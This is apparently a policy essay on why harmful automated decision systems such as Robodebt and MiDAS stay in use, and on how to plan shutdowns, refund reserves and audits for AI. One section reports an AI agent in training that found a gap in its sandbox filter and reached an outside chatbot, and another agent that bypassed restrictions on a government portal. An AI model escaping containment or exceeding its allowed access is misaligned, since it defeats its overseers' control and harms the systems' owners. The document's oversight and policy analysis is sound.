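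After the Ombudsman's 2017 report, some Robodebt officials probably believed that averaging was lawful, but other officials had helped create that belief by misdescribing the earlier advice. Prejudice may also have contributed. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, noted that later internal legal advice seemed to be based on the idea that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", because averaging could not prove the debt, let alone justify a penalty.

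#### Courts endorsed it

The Dutch case fits this explanation best. The Council of State upheld full recovery in December 2012, although the responsible minister wanted something milder. The ministries did not propose the business case until the following year, so the incentive it created cannot explain why he failed to get a milder rule.

Robodebt is the opposite case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to many first-tier tribunal decisions against income averaging, none of which stopped the scheme.

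Court approval also depends partly on the operator's interests, because operators influence which disputes lead to a binding ruling. The Dutch office sought such rulings, while Human Services avoided them by not appealing. We can't tell from either case what neutral courts would have decided if they had seen a fair selection of cases early on.

#### Politics favoured harshness towards claimants

This explanation also fits the Dutch case, particularly from 2013 on. Ministers tightened checks on the childcare allowance that year because of a fraud against other benefits. Even before it had a business case to protect, the government had refused to spare parents who acted in good faith.

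Harshness does not explain Medicare Advantage, where large insurers exploit the formula, or GPT-4o. In Robodebt and Michigan, it is hard to separate from profit. A government that promises to catch cheats usually also expects to recover money from them, so the same promise serves both motives.

Political beliefs can end programmes as well as protect them. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, the political scientist Peter deLeon (1982) argues that governments end programmes to cut costs, to get rid of inefficiency, or for ideological reasons, and he considers ideology the most important. That would help to explain why Robodebt survived for years even though its failure to deliver its savings was a financial reason to end it.

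#### No substitute existed

The Post Office had wanted to replace Horizon since 2012 but could not open its branches without it. This problem is common in government, not only with software. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, most policy terminations lead to a successor policy, so officials who want to end a policy usually have to build a replacement.

The explanation is weaker where the operator could have changed the rule and kept the software. Human Services had employed staff who checked records by hand, and by September 2014 Dutch managers had approved proportionate awards in some cases. OpenAI had GPT-5 ready but restored GPT-4o because paying users did not accept the replacement.

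### How hard it is to end any programme

A long delay is evidence that profit slows retirement only if programmes that nobody profits from end faster. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how governments end programmes, and much of their work suggests that delay is normal.

Eugene Bardach, one of the first to study policy termination, wrote in 1976 that it "is not often attempted and it rarely succeeds". Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues (2024) quote this remark in *Testing theories of policy growth* and explain that a policy gives interest groups resources and a reason to organise, so its support builds up over time. They found that close ties between organised interests and government were the main driver of environmental policy growth in 21 rich countries. They measured how policies accumulate, so their evidence about why policies are hard to remove is only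 indirect.

In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, deLeon (1977) calls ending a programme emotionally unpalatable as well as politically difficult. He argues that agencies need an internal incentive to evaluate their own work honestly and stop what fails. The Dutch business case gave the benefits office the opposite incentive. In *Afterward*, deLeon (1997) still found termination difficult, especially when unlikely allies united out of self-interest. Insurers and pensioners in Medicare Advantage are such an alliance.

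#### A count of American agencies

The evidence is mixed. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) counted 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, although Lewis gives the figure as 62. An earlier study by Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out every agency the government both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973.

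Lewis identifies political turnover as a primary cause of agency termination and finds that an agency is most at risk when its opponents take power. Robodebt partly fits this pattern. It ended under the coalition that had introduced it, but the Royal Commission and the second settlement came after a change of government, when new ministers could expose the scheme without implicating themselves.

Lewis's count overstates how much governments give up, because the US Congress usually transfers an abolished agency's functions elsewhere. Michigan similarly ended automatic fraud findings but kept MiDAS.

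#### Leprosy isolation

*Termination of the leprosy isolation policy in the US and Japan* (Sato and Frantz, 2005) describes how both countries kept laws for isolating people with leprosy long after effective drugs appeared in the 1940s. Japan renewed compulsory isolation in 1953 and did not repeal the law until 1996. The United States reportedly made its last compulsory admission in 1960 but left the word "detention" in the statute until 1985.

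Governments made no money from these laws. Influential doctors and officials defended the institutions they had built. Many patients feared losing their homes after decades inside, and in a 1965 Japanese survey only 16 percent intended to leave. American staff objected when Congress considered removing the extra pay they had long received for supposedly dangerous work.

Both countries ended the policy only after they had guaranteed patients a place to live and let existing staff keep their extra pay. When Japan repealed its law, 5,413 patients were living in the institutions, and six of them left in the next two years. The government also apologised, and patients later used the apology to win compensation in court. In Ben-Shahar's model, the risk of an admission being used this way deters admissions of error, and that risk was present here even though the case involved no product and no profit.

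The history shows that a harmful policy can last for decades without making money for the government. Private gains may still have mattered, since homes and extra pay gave patients and staff something to protect. Like GPT-4o's users, the patients defended something that could also harm them.

#### What health officials report

*Patterns and correlates of mis-implementation in state chronic disease public health practice* (Padek, Mazzucca and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 643 employees of US state health departments. Of the respondents, 48.5 percent said that ineffective programmes at least sometimes continued when they should have ended. When asked to choose up to three reasons, 43 percent chose funders' priorities, 43 percent policymakers' demands and 37 percent the habit of maintaining the status quo. Respondents who said that layers of authority impeded decisions about programmes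 were more likely to report that ineffective ones continued.

But about half said that effective programmes at least sometimes ended too soon, and 88 percent gave a loss or change of funding as a reason. Programmes seem to last while someone pays for them, whether or not they work. A separate survey, *Perspectives on program mis-implementation among U.S. local public health departments*, found that sustained funding was the most common reason for keeping a programme that should have ended. Fifty-six percent chose it, while 29 percent chose the ease of maintaining the programme and 28 percent the lack of an alternative.

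These are staff opinions about programmes such as cancer screening, and continued funding is not the same as profit. But they suggest that money and inertia usually work together, because a programme with a secure budget is the easiest to leave alone.

### How much is left for profit

Governments are slow to end things anyway, so profit has to explain extra delay or behaviour that inertia would not produce. The profit explanation is strongest in Medicare Advantage. CMS had the authority to adopt a recalculated model that would have saved public money, but it dropped the model for 2027, citing the strain on the industry. None of the four rival explanations fits this case as well.

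Profit explains less in the other cases. It explains much of Robodebt's launch and expansion, and why the Dutch office prioritized checks over parents' objections. It may have slowed Michigan's refunds. There is little sign of it in the long search for Horizon's replacement, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure its effect on GPT-4o.

Gaining from a faulty system is also different from gaining by not paying for its errors. The government did not consistently gain from apportionment while staff used it, but it saved a great deal by not refunding the debts. Any operator with enough past mistakes has a motive to avoid refunds, even if the mistakes were innocent. That motive therefore explains slow refunds in more cases than the profitability of the original flaw does.

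These judgements rest on seven cases, two of them from the same Australian agency, and there are five obstacles and four rival explanations to choose from in explaining them. All seven are well known partly because they went badly, whereas a profitable error that an operator corrects within a month does not lead to a public inquiry. The study of 61 cancelled systems cannot be used to identify such cases, because it did not record who had gained.

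Slow litigation, which Johnson and colleagues also noticed, may explain some of the delay in the Robodebt, Horizon and Michigan cases. But the operators chose to defend those lawsuits, so the litigation was partly a form of resistance.

Official inquiries do not settle the question of motive either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and it applied an Australian legal principle that graver allegations need stronger proof. Its decision to clear four people is therefore weak evidence about whether the promised savings influenced their departments. The two Dutch committees also differed in how much weight they gave the proceeds of fraud control. Inquiries mainly examine what individuals knew and intended, but a budget can influence an organisation's decisions without anyone intending the harm.

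### Evidence that would separate profit from inertia

The strongest evidence that profit, rather than inertia, keeps flaws in place would be an organisation promptly correcting the errors that hurt it while leaving those that help it. An organisation that is merely slow should be slow to fix every error, including those that cost it money. Plaintiffs in several of the lawsuits over Medicare Advantage chart reviews accuse insurers of correcting errors selectively in this way.

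Researchers could run the same test on a public agency if they had access to Services Australia's register of possible legal breaches. They could sort the issues by who gained from each one, then compare how long the agency took to correct them. Profit would be the likelier explanation if errors that favoured the treasury lasted longer than equally complicated errors that favoured claimants, and inertia would be the likelier one if both kinds lasted about as long. The child support error is one case that favours inertia, because it moved money between parents and still went uncorrected for about seven years.

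Comparing American states could also help. The company that built MiDAS was selling similar systems elsewhere, and few states, if any, had penalties as high as Michigan's. If states with similar software and lower penalties corrected false findings just as slowly, the penalty income would look unimportant. Researchers would also have to allow for Michigan's staff cuts.

Internal records could show whether officials considered money at all in their decision. The Dutch advice of August 2019 is direct evidence that they did, since it mentions lost revenue, along with other reasons, as a reason to keep collecting. Similar records may be among the million or more documents that lawyers expected to examine in Michigan. The most useful would be drafts and emails from the weeks when officials first learned of the errors, before they had a lawsuit to defend.

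## What the cases imply for AI shutdown and rollback plans

An operator can plan for a shutdown without knowing how much of any delay would come from profit rather than inertia, but it has to plan early. In the model of the decision to stop, the agency would gain by retiring its software in month 3 but lose heavily by retiring it in month 36. An operator that starts planning only after the flaw comes to light may be unable to avoid much of that loss.

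### What the rules require in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, software that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits counts as high-risk AI. Three of its articles deal with stopping such a system:

- **Article 14:** the provider, which is the company that develops the system, must design it so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt and can override or reverse its output.
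- **Article 20:** a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- **Article 26:** a deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must suspend it without undue delay if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. It must also tell the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first. The Act would probably not cover Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic.

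US federal agencies had an earlier deadline. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which gave them a year to bring "high-impact" AI, including software that decides benefits, up to minimum standards such as testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Since 3 April 2026 they have had to stop using high-impact AI that falls short.

However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a standard after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. An agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work could easily make the second argument. The Post Office relied on a similar exception in procurement law each time it extended Fujitsu's contract. The memo also doesn't bind the states, so it would not have applied to MiDAS.

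The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary. It advises organisations to have a process for decommissioning AI safely and to decide in advance who will deactivate a system that isn't working as intended.

Australia has concentrated on disclosure and accountability. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate using personal information. The Royal Commission into Robodebt called for a single legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

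Most of these rules are about suspending a system. None requires an operator that has stopped one to search its old decisions for errors and refund people who haven't complained.

### Two quick stops in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox, a closed test environment, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

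OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company will not resume training that model and plans to start a new run. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

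In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system fails, the models' output stops too, so the fault can't leave a model running unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In September, nearly all the delay came between the employee's acknowledgement and the manual stop. A faster switch shortens that interval only if the person on duty has the authority to use it and knows when to.

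This pause mainly set back OpenAI, which lost a training run and several days of work. No customer depended on the models. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere. TechSpot reports that another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

The other quick stop affected paying customers. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it announced the same day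 that it was disabling both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government was concerned about a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. But a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Addington (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*.

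So a company can withdraw a very popular model within hours if someone outside it has the legal power to require it. Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, and it had no false debts to refund. Its older models stayed available, so customers could use those instead.

But customers had no warning, and security teams lost a tool they were using to find and fix software flaws. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order did little for security, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and remained available, and that it gave OpenAI a commercial advantage. The government officials who gave the order suffered almost none of these harms.

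### Measures for each obstacle

The earlier cases shared five obstacles. The table sets eight measures against four of them.

| Obstacle | Measures |
|---|---|
| Someone has already counted the income | Audit before booking savings; escrow for penalties |
| Liability grows with every decision | Refund reserve; log of every decision |
| The organisation that gains controls the evidence | Outside authority to stop; expiry unless renewed |
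| The operator depends on a supplier | Ownership of code and data; fallback that staff practise |

The fifth obstacle, that many users share in the gains from the flaw, is the hardest to plan for. People who would lose a dental benefit or a favourite chatbot have a real complaint that no audit or reserve will resolve. Phasing in the change, as CMS did with the V28 risk model, gives them time to adjust but leaves the flaw in place for longer.

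### Money that nobody can spend yet

Robodebt's savings entered the Australian budget before the scheme's pilot began. An audit rule would stop the treasury from counting any savings until an independent auditor had checked a sample of real decisions. The treasury would then count only money that the agency had collected and that people could no longer contest, minus the cost of running the system. With this rule, a bad pilot would no longer cause a budget shortfall.

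The US Congress has a stricter rule for laws that give an agency mandatory funding for administration or enforcement. The official estimate leaves out any extra revenue or savings that the work may produce. In 2022 the rule kept well over $100 billion of expected tax revenue out of the headline estimate for a law that expanded tax enforcement.

That example also supports the main argument against the rule. If a budget records the cost of checks but not the money they recover, useful checks look like waste and legislators may not pay for them. It is better to count the savings late than never. Even if the savings are counted late, a ministry can set a private target, as the Dutch ministries did when they agreed on the business case between themselves.

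Escrow applies the same idea to penalties. A third party holds the money, and neither the agency nor the legislature can spend it until the appeals are over. Similarly, when a company challenges an EU competition fine, the European Commission keeps any provisional payment out of the budget until the courts have finished. If Michigan had used escrow, its legislature could not have spent penalties on job training before the agency had reviewed the findings behind them.

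An escrow that ends with the appeal period would still have failed in Michigan, where many of the accused missed a 30-day limit because they never saw the letter. The period should begin only when the agency can show that the person received notice. Escrow also doesn't help people whose wages the state has already taken, because they still can't use the money. If most of the penalties are correct, escrow delays money the public is owed. The EU's top court has held that the Commission owes interest on fines the courts annul, so holding the money in escrow doesn't remove the whole cost of a wrong penalty.

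A refund reserve covers the debts that errors create by having the operator set aside the expected cost of correcting errors for each decision. In Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls, an operator gains by staying silent because some victims never claim. A reserve removes that gain if the operator pays in for every expected error, whether or not anyone complains, and can't recover the unclaimed money until an auditor has checked the old decisions.

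American nuclear operators must set money aside for dismantling their plants while the plants are still earning. Coal regulators, by contrast, let some large companies promise to restore mined land without depositing money or buying a bond, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

A finance ministry can reasonably object that a reserve ties up money the government could spend on benefits now, since a government is unlikely to go bankrupt and can borrow later if necessary. The reserve is still useful because it charges the agency for errors as they happen, instead of leaving a later government to pay. A more serious problem is that the size of the reserve depends on the estimated error rate, which the operator has reason to understate, so someone else should make the estimate.

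### Who can stop the system, and when permission runs out

Someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on a system should be able to stop it. Robodebt's officials decided whether to seek legal advice, and the Ombudsman, who could only make recommendations, relied on them for documents. An outside authority needs the power to order a halt and the right to see legal advice, audit results and complaints directly, so that the operator can't choose which ones it sees.

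American politicians disagree about who should have the power to shut down AI systems. Stan reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order that a dangerous AI system be slowed or stopped. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, and a senator blocked it in September 2026. The same month, California's governor ordered officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

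The order against Anthropic is the best recent test of an outside authority, and it shows why companies fear one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model becomes too dangerous, and notes that the government already had a poor relationship with Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that export law was a suitable basis for the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the administration still had not published the framework it now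 uses for new models in October.

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. For a benefits system, that could mean published criteria for stopping the system, written reasons within a few days, and a stop order that lapses unless a court or tribunal confirms it. People who profit from a system may keep it too long, but these limits would not remove the opposite risk that someone who can stop it, and isn't held responsible for the resulting delays, may do so too readily.

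With an expiry date, no one has to order a halt. The system's legal permission ends on a fixed day unless someone makes a case for renewal, so an official who avoids a decision ends the system instead of prolonging it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues similarly that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

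American states have tried setting expiry dates for whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Several later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and ended few agencies. Texas kept its law and has abolished about 40 agencies outright since the late 1970s.

Renewal can easily become routine. The Post Office's agreements with Fujitsu had end dates, but the Post Office repeatedly extended them because it had no replacement ready. An expiry date therefore does little to ensure that a system is retired unless the operator must also prove, well before that date, that it could manage without the system.

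A strict expiry can also hurt people who rely on a service. If a benefit payment system's permission to operate lapses during a political dispute, claimants may go without money. A safer rule ends the system's power to create debts or refuse claims but lets existing payments continue.

### Being able to leave, and to undo

The Post Office depended on its supplier's code. A buyer can avoid this by acquiring the code, or by having a third party hold a copy for release if the supplier fails or the contract ends. In the United States, memo M-25-22, which covers buying AI and accompanies M-25-21, requires federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they sign new contracts, including through terms on moving their data.

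An agency that owned the code would also need the skills to run it, as the failure of the Post Office's in-house replacement suggests. Owning a current AI model is usually unrealistic anyway, because few companies will sell the model behind their main product. An agency can more easily insist on owning its written rules, its instructions to the model, its test cases and the record of every decision. It also needs the right to keep using an earlier version for a fixed period, because it cannot roll back to a version the supplier has withdrawn. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice before the final withdrawal of GPT-4o.

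To reverse a decision, staff need to know how the system reached it. For each decision, the agency should log the data the system used, the version of the software and its instructions, the legal rule the system applied, the result, any human approval, and every letter sent and payment taken. An AI model can give a different answer when someone repeats the question, so the agency must keep the original answer.

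Without such a record, an operator may face the same problem Australia did with income apportionment, when the cost of reopening old files became an argument for validating the debts. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for debts that can go unchallenged for decades.

Keeping everything has its own dangers. A detailed file on each claimant's work and income is attractive to thieves, and officials may be tempted to search it for new grounds for suspicion. Customers dislike retention too. Anthropic required 30 days' storage of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate attacks on its safeguards, and said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". An agency could limit the danger by letting staff open the log only for an appeal, an audit or a refund, and by deleting each entry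 once nobody can challenge the decision.

Finally, an agency needs another way to do the work, and staff must use it often enough to stay competent. England could withdraw its exam grading model within days because schools had already submitted teachers' grades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to take over. The order against Anthropic gives any organisation that uses an outside AI model a further reason to keep an alternative, since a supplier may have to withdraw the model on the day it receives an order.

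Keeping a manual fallback means paying for two systems. Manual work is also slower, so claimants may wait longer for money. It isn't necessarily more accurate either, since staff had used apportionment for about thirty years. A fallback should therefore pass the same audits as the software it replaces.

### A worked plan for an overpayment agent

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an AI agent to compare benefit records with employers' payroll data and issue debt notices. It expects 2,000 debts a month, averaging $1,000 each, with a 10 percent penalty. The figures in this example are invented.

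#### Before launch

For three months the agent works on real cases but sends no letters, while staff decide the same cases by hand. The agency publishes the legal advice on its method. The agent may not treat a person's silence as proof of a debt, as both Robodebt and MiDAS did. The budget includes no savings until an outside audit at month 12, and the agent's permission to issue debts ends at month 18 unless the legislature renews it.

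An officer in the state audit office, whose pay and budget don't depend on the debts, can stop the agent at any time. Every three months, the officer tests the shutdown without warning and measures how long notices keep going out after the alert.

#### The triggers

Each month staff recalculate a random sample of 200 debts by hand, which keeps them in practice. At four hours a debt and $60 an hour, this costs $48,000. The agent stops if 10 or more of the 200 are wrong.

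If the true error rate is 2 percent, the sample would cross this threshold by chance in less than one month in a hundred, or roughly once a decade. If the true rate is 10 percent, the sample would fail to cross it in less than one month in a hundred. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time would stop in about half of all months, so the agency can't tolerate that rate for long.

Two other triggers concern the law, because checking a sample can't show that the rule itself is unlawful. If staff recalculated debts using apportionment, every one would look correct. The first trigger is a tribunal rejecting the agent's method, after which the agency has 28 days to appeal or stop using the method for everyone. The second is legal advice that questions the method, which must reach the audit officer within five working days, even if it is only a draft.

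#### When the agent fails

At the start of month 9, the supplier updates the model, and the new version begins to count some holiday pay twice. The monthly sample finds 24 wrong debts, or 12 percent. The agency must then meet these deadlines:

| Time after the sample result | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The audit officer stops new debt notices |
| 24 hours | The agency suspends collection of all debts issued since the update |
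| 7 days | The audit officer publishes the error rate and the reason for the halt |
| 14 days | The agency writes to everyone affected and explains the fault |
| 30 days | Staff finish checking the affected debts |
| 45 days | The agency pays refunds without requiring applications |
| 60 days | The audit officer allows a restart, or the agent's permission ends |

The agent has issued 18,000 debts by this point. The agency can see from the log that the earlier version passed every audit and that 2,000 debts date from after the update. About 240 of those are probably wrong. The agency runs the saved data through the earlier version, and the results differ or are unclear in 400 cases. Checking those by hand takes staff 1,600 hours and costs $96,000. Twelve trained people working 150 hours a month each could finish in time. The monthly audit needs only five or six people, so the agency must keep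 the others in practice too.

| | With the log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debts that staff must check by hand | 400 | 18,000 |
| Staff time | 1,600 hours | 72,000 hours |
| Cost of checking | $96,000 | $4.32 million |
| Time needed by 12 people | Under a month | 40 months |

Each wrong debt costs up to $1,200 to correct, including a $1,000 refund and $200 in compensation. For 240 people that comes to $288,000, and checking brings the total to $384,000. The agency has put 5 percent of the $1,200, or $60, into the reserve for every debt, and the reserve now holds $1.08 million. The $24,000 in wrongly charged penalties comes back from escrow.

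The reserve could run out. If a 12 percent error rate had gone unnoticed for all nine months, 2,160 people would have been owed about $2.6 million, and the treasury would have had to pay the $1.5 million that the reserve could not cover. The plan should commit the treasury in advance to paying any shortfall, or officials will have a reason to avoid finding that many errors.

#### What the halt costs other people

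While the agent is off, the agency issues almost no debts and stops recovering about $2 million a month. Most of that money is only delayed, because the agency can still collect genuine debts later. No budget depends on the money yet.

The delay can also hurt recipients. Someone the agency is overpaying may keep receiving the money for two months and then face a larger debt. The agency could reduce this harm by telling people during the halt that their records don't match, without demanding anything, and by writing off any overpayment that builds up because its checks were suspended. If 1,000 people were each overpaid $150 this way, the write-off would cost $150,000.

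The monthly audits cost $576,000 a year, about 2.4 percent of the $24 million of debts the agent is meant to raise. A minister will be tempted to cut the audits after a year or two without an alarm. The agency would then lose its measure of the error rate and the regular practice its staff need to replace the agent. The legislature should therefore make the audits a condition of renewing the agent's permission.
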